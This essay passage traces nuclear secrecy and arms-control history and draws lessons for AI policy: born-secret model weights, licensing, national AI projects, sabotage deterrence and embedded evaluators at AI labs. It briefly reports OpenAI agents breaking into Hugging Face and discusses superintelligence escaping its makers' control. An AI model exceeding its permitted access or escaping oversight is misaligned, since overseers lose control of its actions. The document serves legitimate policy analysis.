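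The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work, and Britain built reactors at Windscale in the north of England to make the plutonium. It tested the bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

Britain had people who had helped design the American bomb, and it still needed almost six years to build its own. This supports Wellerstein's view that information is rarely the deciding factor, though Britain was also short of money after the war. American officials who distrusted British security had a good argument, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British team. His arrest in 1950 ended talks on restoring cooperation. Congress relaxed the law for Britain only in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

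### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing restricted data in an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources. Government lawyers accepted that individual facts in the article were public, but argued that it was dangerous because it brought together and explained ideas that nobody had published together before.

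Secrecy made more sense for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect" (Secrecy News, 2021). In 1979 he supported the government's case.

Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish, at least until a full trial. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war, which would also end free speech. While the case continued, a researcher working for the magazine's side found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the government had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

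The law had delayed the article for about half a year and brought it far more readers. Warren's order applied only to this case and does not bind other courts. The case ended before any appeals court ruled on the order, so nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would have upheld it. The case shows that a judge may stop one publisher for a time, but that such an order does little once others can reconstruct the same facts.

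### Restricted data inside an AI model

Some restricted data may already be inside AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating restricted data, even if it combined public sources as Morland did. The government could demand to examine the model's answers and ask a court to stop the company from releasing the model.

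Zhang and Henderson distinguish models by how developers release them. If a company keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers are restricted. If it publishes the weights and users can extract restricted information from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. The company could not withdraw copies already downloaded. Federal law might also override the nuclear parts of state AI legislation, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

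Liability under the Act requires intent to cause harm or reason to expect it, and an AI company can deny both. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren inferred the magazine's reason to expect harm from the danger of the information itself, and that companies have warned publicly that their models might soon help people make such weapons. Their conclusion that a company would very probably be liable seems too confident, because their main precedent is a temporary order against a magazine, not a conviction. A company that tested its model and blocked dangerous answers would also have a much better defence than one that ignored its own warnings.

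Zhang and Henderson also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information, after which the government classified his work. According to Bernstein, Bethe dismissed the design as worthless. If the legal category covers a student's unworkable bomb, it might also cover many harmless answers from an AI model. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether governments should concentrate on later steps instead of information.

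### Could Congress classify AI research from birth?

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover methods of training AI models, so the government would need a new law to make them secret from birth. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to grant this power explicitly, because American courts no longer let agencies claim such large powers from vague statutes.

The constitutional difficulty is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the very high standard for stopping publication in advance. Mark and Scher think AI research would get similar protection, particularly at universities. They see the *Progressive* order as the closest precedent for an exception, but in that case the government already had evidence of what hydrogen bombs could do, and they wrote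 in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. That makes it easier to argue that AI is dangerous, but it does not show that publishing a particular training method would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

Weights are probably easier to restrict than ideas. In the 1990s a graduate student challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. The courts treated the human-readable code as a form of speech, and an appeal court distinguished it from code that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher argue that weights belong in this second category, because researchers read and discuss training algorithms but do not discuss a model by going through its trillions of numbers one by one. The student's case ended before the Supreme Court considered it, so this remains a prediction.

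Mark and Scher therefore expect a licence for releasing models to survive in court more easily than a ban on publishing research. A licensing agency would need clear standards, quick decisions, review by a judge and a justification for any refusal. Deciding quickly may be hard, since they estimate that an agency may need up to 208 days to get approval for a single new set of questions to companies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, point out that some proposed licensing rules would in practice outlaw open-weight versions of the most capable models, because a developer who has published the weights cannot monitor or update the copies as the rules would require. Governments once tried to restrict particular kinds of open software, such as strong encryption, but never came close to prohibiting open software in general.

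A government project could avoid much of the constitutional problem by using contracts. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the CIA's right to enforce a former officer's agreement to submit his writings for review. Researchers who joined a project like the one Aschenbrenner foresees could sign the same kind of agreement. But the agreement would not bind a professor or a rival company that discovered the same method independently, a case that "born secret" was meant to cover.

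Groves's rule for the Smyth Report would leave little AI research to classify, since Chinese models usually trail the best American ones by months, not years. Anyone who wants to classify AI methods has to argue that a lead of months is worth protecting.

### What secrecy law gained and what it cost

Mark and Scher point to a good record since 1945. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are no well-known reports of a terrorist group obtaining one. They suggest secrecy law may have contributed indirectly. But limited access to fissile material explains most of this record at least as well. Bernstein thinks the information needed to build a bomb has long been in circulation and that controlling the material is what matters.

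The Act also came too late to affect the Soviet bomb of 1949, since Fuchs and Hall had passed on the plutonium design before Congress voted. The best evidence for the law's usefulness probably comes from the hydrogen bomb, whose principle French weapons scientists struggled to find in the 1960s. Some of them have since said that they learned which of their ideas was right from a British official's hint. If so, secrecy had delayed France, though the Soviet Union found the principle by itself.

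The harms of secrecy are easier to document. The uranium monopoly was secret, so Groves could not use it to explain to Congress why he expected the American atomic monopoly to last so long. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that people with different secret information could therefore never persuade one another. Yet Washington had to choose between relying on a few atomic bombs and paying for a much larger conventional army, and the right choice depended on whether the atomic monopoly would last five years or twenty.

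Wellerstein told D'Agostino that secrecy also contributed to the size of the American nuclear stockpile, which passed 30,000 warheads in the 1960s, because few people outside the government knew how large it was. This is plausible but hard to prove. The Soviet Union was far more secretive and eventually built even more warheads, but rivalry between the two countries drove both programmes.

Over-classification is the best-documented harm of atomic secrecy. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had several thousand copies of *Scientific American* destroyed because of an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, although he had carefully left out restricted data. The United States also kept its research on fusion power secret until 1958. Bernstein, who worked at Los Alamos in 1957, recalls that when the Americans and Russians presented their work, the Russians had more to teach. Shapin describes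 how stricter political vetting after Fuchs's arrest also made it harder for the weapons laboratories to get the scientists they needed.

Defenders of classification reply that releasing too much is a worse mistake than releasing too little. Lewis Strauss, who headed the commission in the 1950s, argued that officials can always publish a secret later but can't take it back once it is out. Wellerstein grants that this makes sense for any single fact, since publishing one number about a bomb brings little benefit and might help a hostile state. But officials apply the same reasoning to millions of facts, and their cautious decisions together shut the public out of the debate. They also can't easily justify a particular decision, because the explanation would reveal the secret.

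Strauss's argument is strongest for AI weights, because nobody can recall a published file. It is weaker for training methods, which other researchers may discover within months. Caution also does more harm in AI than it did with bomb designs, because a method the government keeps secret might have helped businesses, scientists or people trying to make models safer. AI secrets also lose their value quickly. The bomb design of 1945 would still be dangerous in the hands of anyone with enough plutonium, but few people would now want to steal GPT-4. Congress put no time limit on restricted data, but a secrecy law for AI could reasonably let protection expire after a year or two unless officials justified extending it.

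## Bohr's case for an open world, 1944–1950

Groves released the Smyth Report so that thousands of project workers would keep quiet about everything it left out. Niels Bohr wanted openness for a different reason. He thought governments building atomic weapons in secret would each prepare for the worst, and that no agreement could restrain them unless each could see what the others were doing. He took this argument to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and to the United Nations in 1950, but no government adopted it.

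### The argument, step by step

Bohr had refused to help Szilard keep fission secret in 1939, and in early 1943 he still doubted that anyone could build a bomb during the war. That autumn he escaped from occupied Denmark to Sweden, and the Royal Air Force flew him to England. British officials then told him about the American project, and he spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos.

He set out his argument in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and a supplement dated 24 March 1945. He later published long passages from both in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). It runs roughly as follows:

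1. The American lead will be short. The project had turned out smaller than physicists expected, and they kept finding easier ways to make the material. Bohr thought that any large industrial country might soon be able to build bombs.
2. A short lead buys little safety. Without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.
3. Hidden work leads to more hidden work, because each government fears that the others are ahead.
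4. Ordinary treaties cannot stop a competition that governments prepare in secret. Control requires them to exchange information and open their factories, including military ones, to inspection.
5. Governments will accept inspection only if all of them get a guarantee of security in return. That takes trust, but they share the danger, so talking about it could help to create the trust.
6. The Americans and British should therefore approach the Soviet Union while the three countries are still allies and the bomb is unfinished. A later offer would look like coercion.

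Bohr was right that the lead would be short. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the science for Roosevelt, told the war secretary in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Bohr also had a practical reason to think inspection could work, since making uranium-235 or plutonium requires special plants.

The evidence that secret work leads to more secret work is mixed. The American project supports Bohr, because its founders feared a German bomb and could not find out how little Germany was doing. An Allied intelligence mission learned this only in November 1944, from papers it found in Strasbourg. The project continued anyway, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left because the Germans had no bomb. Stalin's behaviour supports Bohr less. Spies told him about the Allied work early in the war, but he gave Kurchatov only a small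 laboratory until Hiroshima, so the bomb's power seems to have moved him more than the secrecy around it.

### What Bohr wanted to disclose

Bohr asked for different amounts of openness at different times, and telling a rival that a project exists is very different from handing over its designs.

| Stage | What he wanted governments to disclose | Technical secrets |
|---|---|---|
| First talks, before anyone used the bomb | That the project existed, and what atomic energy might make possible | None needed |
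| A working control agreement | All scientific discoveries, and the activity of every major industrial and military enterprise | He did not mention bomb designs |
| The "open world" of 1948 and 1950 | Information "of any kind desired" about conditions and developments in every country | Unclear, but the words are broad enough to include them |

Bohr thought that in the first talks governments need only ask one another what they would do if a field of physics already public in outline led to something exceptional. Asking this in the summer of 1944 would have told Moscow almost nothing useful about building a bomb. In 1941 Soviet spies had passed on the British finding that a bomb was feasible, and Fuchs was about to start work at Los Alamos. The Americans would have disclosed a secret the Soviets already had, but doing so might have made them look honest to an ally.

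Bohr himself was careful with secrets. According to Finn Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Bohr received a letter in the spring of 1944 from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza, an old colleague, inviting him to the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service suspected a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and the service helped him write his refusal. Aaserud, who directed the Niels Bohr Archive in Copenhagen, adds that even after the war Bohr preferred to approach statesmen privately, one at a time.

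By 1948 Bohr wanted to go further, and in a memorandum for George Marshall, the American secretary of state, he proposed an immediate offer of mutual openness, without waiting for a control agreement. He thought the offer would do good even if the Soviet Union refused it, because a refusal would be a confession of weakness. This seems too hopeful. Stalin controlled what his own citizens read, so a refusal would have done him little harm at home. Openness would have harmed him far more than it harmed the Americans, since visitors would have seen a ruined country and prisoners mining uranium. Bohr partly acknowledged this in 1950, when he wrote that openness would demand greater changes from countries building new societies in "temporary seclusion".

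Bohr accepted some limits on openness. Robert Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr thought people needed privacy to make mistakes and correct them, but that anything that might threaten the security of the world had to be open to the world. On that principle, governments would have to disclose bomb factories. The blogger johnw quotes Oppenheimer's recollection in *bohr sees a second chance and ups*.

### Churchill, Roosevelt and the Hyde Park note

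Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and adviser to the president. Frankfurter reported that Roosevelt was impressed and wanted to discuss the postwar situation with Churchill on this basis, so Bohr travelled to England with the message.

Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 was a disaster, in Aaserud's word. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had warned that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" might defeat him. Churchill was busy with the coming invasion of France and talked about other matters with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. Six days later, in the *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), Bohr praised the Anglo-American work and warned that nuclear weapons might change relations between countries.

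Roosevelt was friendlier when he saw Bohr on 26 August, expressing strong appreciation of his ideas and promising to raise them with Churchill. Three weeks later the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and rejected the proposal. They wrote in a memorandum that the suggestion to inform the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". They agreed to keep the matter in the utmost secrecy, and the memorandum also promised Britain full cooperation after the war. It is dated 18 September in the official American text, printed with Churchill's *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, and 19 September in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), a copy named after the British code name for the project. The leaders also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, and Churchill told Cherwell that somebody ought to confine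 Bohr, or at least make him see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Roosevelt and Churchill rejected something slightly different from what Bohr had proposed. He wanted to inform the Soviet government, while their note speaks of informing the world. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Roosevelt questioned Bush and Cherwell about Bohr four days after the Hyde Park meeting. The president was "very much disturbed in regard to security" and wanted to know how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush misunderstood Bohr more seriously. He believed that Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and to have Britain and America control it and keep the peace after the war, which is close to the opposite of Bohr's plan.

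Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would spoil relations with Russia, though he felt unable to tell Roosevelt so in front of Cherwell. He did say that he favoured disclosing almost everything after the war and hoped the Russians would join the scientific discussion. The next day, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he reported that he and Groves both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. Bohr's proposal had failed because of his letter from Kapitza, his talks with Frankfurter and Churchill's wish to keep the bomb Anglo-American, though nobody had shown his argument was wrong.

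Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) treats the rejection of Bohr's advice as a lost opportunity, without claiming to know how Stalin would have answered. David Holloway doubts that early notice would have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb of his own. At Potsdam on 24 July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin knew what he meant but showed little interest, then had Kurchatov speed up the Soviet bomb project. By then the Americans had tested a bomb and were about to use one, so Potsdam is a poor test of Bohr's advice to approach the Soviets early.

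Bohr addressed his open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, a little over two weeks before North Korea invaded the South. Talks on control had already failed, and he could not revive them. He refused to join the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to abolish nuclear weapons, because he insisted that any approach begin with a full exchange of information.

Something like the inspection Bohr wanted happened later. Between 1986 and 1989, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped to open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny, as Frank von Hippel describes in the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025). Von Hippel thinks this helped to end the nuclear arms race. But by then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement.

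### Bohr in arguments about AI

Bohr's argument applies well to some questions in AI policy. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs, which was Bohr's central concern. Barak's point that hiding the Manhattan Project's existence did not prevent a race is also consistent with Bohr's view. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen's *Open World Conference 2025*, held for the 75th anniversary of Bohr's letter, discussed data, AI and the legitimate limits of openness.

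Bohr's argument gives little support to people who want labs to publish their weights. He thought that control was possible because inspectors could watch the plants that made the explosive material. A company that publishes its weights gives everyone the finished product, and inspectors have little left to watch except the chips. Bohr's example also gives little support to someone who would pass a lab's research to a rival, because he worked through ministers and presidents and told Roosevelt that his proposal need not hinder the military work.

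A government that followed Bohr's advice could still guard its best models at RAND's highest security level, but it could not hide the project's existence, refuse inspection or put off talks until it had won. Aschenbrenner would put off talks because he wants to offer other countries terms from a position of strength. Bohr's warning about coercion is therefore a better objection to Aschenbrenner's diplomacy than to his security measures.

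### Does a guarded national project provoke rivals?

The best-known modern arguments against an AI Manhattan Project start from its advocates' own forecast. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman adopt two assumptions that most advocates share, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally. They argue that if both are true, a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

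They expect such a race to make war more likely. If China believed that America was about to gain a permanent advantage, it would have a strong motive to attack the project before it succeeded. An advocate of racing can reply that China would hold back because attacking American data centres might start a nuclear war. But Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrents. If he is right, China might prefer the risk of war now to certain defeat later. An advocate who relies on nuclear deterrence therefore has to give up part of the case for racing.

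Katzke and Futerman also expect racing governments to lose control of what they build. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power could escape its makers, and people in a hurry have little time for safety. Aschenbrenner accepts this danger but argues that a well-guarded project would reduce it, because only a country with a comfortable lead can risk slowing down. The disagreement is then about whether a lead of a few months is enough.

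They also fear for democracy at home, since whoever controlled such a system could ignore courts and voters. Aschenbrenner's objection to private chief executives is a fair reply to people who would leave superintelligence to the companies, but not to people who want nobody to build it yet.

Katzke and Futerman propose cooperation instead of racing because they think the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that neither race, and races only because it expects the other to. Reliable information about the other side could then be enough to stop both, much as Bohr hoped. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful because a country that broke it could gain a decisive lead before anybody reacted. Whether he is right depends on whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run in time, which nobody has yet tried to do.

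Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a colder argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which does not depend on trust. Their premises are these:

- A state that built superintelligence first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals have reason to stop it either way.
- Rivals can see such a project coming, because its data centres are huge and draw enormous amounts of power, and spies can fill in the rest.
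- Rivals can disrupt it at a cost they can afford. They could corrupt a training run, attack a power supply by computer or, in the extreme, bomb the site.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that a bid for an AI monopoly would invite sabotage, and that knowing this could deter both sides. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends keeping data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack. It also recommends strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

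The Harris brothers' finding that a cheap attack could disable an expensive data centre supports the premise about sabotage. Advocates of a national project can answer that the government should build data centres that are harder to attack, as the brothers propose. But a state that can no longer slow a project with a computer virus may turn to missiles, or strike before the defences are finished. The premise about visibility looks weaker. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better training method, so a rival might not know when to strike.

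Both papers attribute the provocation to an attempt to win outright, not to lab security. Most of these objections would apply to a country that announced a race for supremacy, even if it left its labs unguarded, but not to one that protected its weights and let rivals see roughly what it was building.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

AI companies have begun to try a limited form of openness without publishing model weights. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators would read internal documents, question staff and study unreleased models, then publish their conclusions. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or would help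 malicious actors.

More than a hundred people soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a highly privileged employee. Companies would be allowed to redact findings only temporarily and on narrow grounds. Jeremie Harris, who with his brother proposed a hardened national project, also signed, so he presumably thinks a lab can admit outsiders and still protect its weights.

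Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet these conditions. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which would pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

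On 15 October Anthropic went much further with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, METR is there by invitation. No other evaluator had this level of access, and some still needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

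METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Earlier that year, METR had studied the risk from AI agents inside four companies, including Anthropic. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Anthropic probably redacted more of the later assessment because studying how fast a lab is improving its methods means asking about its algorithmic insights, which it most wants to hide from rivals.

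OpenAI has so far delivered less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce will have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this as "not comparable" to an employee's access. Apollo Research will send six people for four months and may explain the limits of its work to the public, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

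Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio reported the complaint in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), along with OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the programme exists but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it does not meet Altman's commitment, and he seems right on the published terms.

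The scheme also depends on staff who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

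The labs do have reason for caution, since a visitor could carry secrets out, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos. An evaluator's staff might also later join a rival lab. But a company can vet a handful of people and make them work on its own machines, as OpenAI does with Transluce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this allows deeper access under stronger security controls than testing from outside.

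Bohr wanted rival governments to see into each other's programmes, and embedded evaluators give them only a little of that access. Beijing can read what METR publishes, but it has no say in who the evaluators are and no way to check what the company blacked out. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones a foreign government would worry about most. To reassure each other, the United States and China would each have to admit inspectors whom the other also trusted. Neither company's arrangement includes such inspectors.

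## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan of 1946

Bohr never explained in detail how governments should control atomic energy once they had agreed to be open about it. Five consultants to the American State Department tried to work this out in seven weeks early in 1946. Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy in December 1945, and the American delegate would need a proposal.

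Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, supervised the work with a committee that included General Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the consultants. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics, and the other three consultants were executives at telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published their plan in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which people soon called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

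### Why inspectors were not enough

The consultants began with the idea most people had after Hiroshima, that countries would promise not to make atomic bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. But a country that wants atomic power needs much the same mines and plants as a country that wants bombs, and a reactor running on natural uranium makes plutonium as it operates. Inspectors would have to keep judging what each plant was really for as long as it ran.

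The Acheson–Lilienthal Report cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check the workers as well as the instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were employed. The report argued that able people would not want such a job, and that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new methods. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating and might start a secret project in case they were. The consultants who wrote the report concluded unanimously that inspection was necessary but could not be the main safeguard.

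### An authority that would own the mines

Their answer was to take the dangerous work away from countries altogether and give it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material and building the weapon. On this test the Authority alone would do the following:

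- prospect for, mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material;
- enrich uranium;
- run the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- do research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science, build small research reactors, and run power reactors on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from these licensed reactors and half from the Authority's own.

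Ownership by the Authority made cheating much easier to detect. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to prove that the ore was going into bombs. Under the plan, any mine that the Authority did not run was illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report called the opening of such a mine a "red light" because other governments could react at once, without waiting for evidence about the ore. The same applied to a reactor or an enrichment plant.

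A government might also seize one of the Authority's plants. The United Nations could post only a token guard there, which any large host country could overpower. The Authority would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among the major countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a government would still need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war, which would give its neighbours time to prepare.

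The plan would also have ended most atomic secrecy, though in stages. Delegates would first receive enough theory to judge the proposal. The Authority would then get the information it needed for each task as it took that task on, with bomb construction last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. Lower estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet programme are also about a year, and the spies had already delivered most of that help by March 1946. Openness would therefore have done less harm than the committee thought.

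### Where the technical assumptions failed

The consultants relied on denaturing, which meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element so that it would no longer explode properly. Chemical processes cannot separate the two isotopes. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, since power reactors still run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but a country with an enrichment plant can undo the mixing. It works badly for plutonium, because adding plutonium-240 rules out a gun-type bomb but not an implosion bomb.

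The government had to qualify the claim about denaturing within weeks. Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls* quotes a State Department statement of 9 April 1946, which said that a country would probably need one to three years to build a plant that could reverse denaturing and make enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant would need only some months. The department concluded that denaturing could not remove the danger by itself. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move, but the plan left half of atomic power to countries and companies partly because of denaturing.

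The assumption about uranium lasted only a little longer. The consultants knew that the world had a good deal of uranium, but geologists had told them that rich deposits occurred only in special conditions, so they expected the Authority to have limited areas to watch. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that by the 1950s prospectors had found too much uranium for anyone to own all the mines. Groves and the CIA had made a similar mistake when they forecast the Soviet bomb.

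The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also said that nobody could make light atoms fuse on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States did it in a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. This weakened the plan less than the gas centrifuge later did, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would still have been control of both. The centrifuge let countries enrich uranium in plants far smaller than Oak Ridge, with much less electricity, and such plants are easier to hide. The red-light principle still holds despite all these errors, but more of the warning signs would have been hard for the Authority to detect.

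### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, did not want to just present somebody else's plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that he may also have wanted to limit the risk to the United States and protect private industry. They also report another historian's less charitable view that he designed the plan as propaganda.

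He told the UN commission on 14 June 1946, in the speech printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that its members had to choose between "the quick and the dead". His proposal kept the Authority but differed from the consultants' plan in several ways:

- Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself or a friend from punishment.
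- The process would start with a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's.
- Private companies could keep mining and refining, with the Authority inspecting or licensing them.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when control was working.

Historians don't agree on how much of the Baruch Plan was new. OSTI's *International Control* counts enforcement as the one major change. The consultants had deliberately avoided the subject because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. They had also left open when the United States would stop making bombs, a question Baruch settled in his own country's favour. According to *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable in which the Australian foreign minister passed on the terms to his government, bomb-making would stop only after governments had agreed on a control system,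 put it into effective operation and set the punishments.

### Gromyko's proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Countries would punish violators under their own laws. The Security Council would oversee two committees, one to exchange information and one to see that countries kept the agreement, and the veto would apply to both.

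| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them | Companies run most, under licence or inspection | Countries keep them |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto in force |
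| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The United States gives them up after control works | The United States destroys them within three months |

Baruch's speech was received warmly in public, but delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", as Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported. The commission still approved the plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It could only make recommendations, however, and the Soviet Union opposed the plan in the Security Council, where it had a veto, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The talks dragged on until the Soviet atomic test of 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts.

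The United States and the Soviet Union kept working on atomic bombs while their diplomats negotiated. The United States exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. Its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. American officials could not reasonably have agreed to destroy their bombs within three months, because they would have had only a Soviet promise in return and no inspection system to check it. After several years of secret work, the Soviet Union could then have had the only bombs in the world.

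Soviet officials had an equally good reason to refuse the sequence the Americans proposed. A survey would have shown Washington where Soviet mines and plants were and how far behind the Soviet project was. It would also have given the United States new targets while it still had its bombs and the aircraft to drop them. If Congress or a later president had then abandoned the plan, the Soviet Union could not have taken the information back. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could stop the process without losing much.

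The same imbalance was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, although people often blame Baruch for it. The report assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons. That assurance may have been needed to persuade Congress, but it told Soviet readers that their own country would be at a disadvantage until the transition was complete. Baruch did make the offer less polite, and his survey made the first step worse for Moscow.

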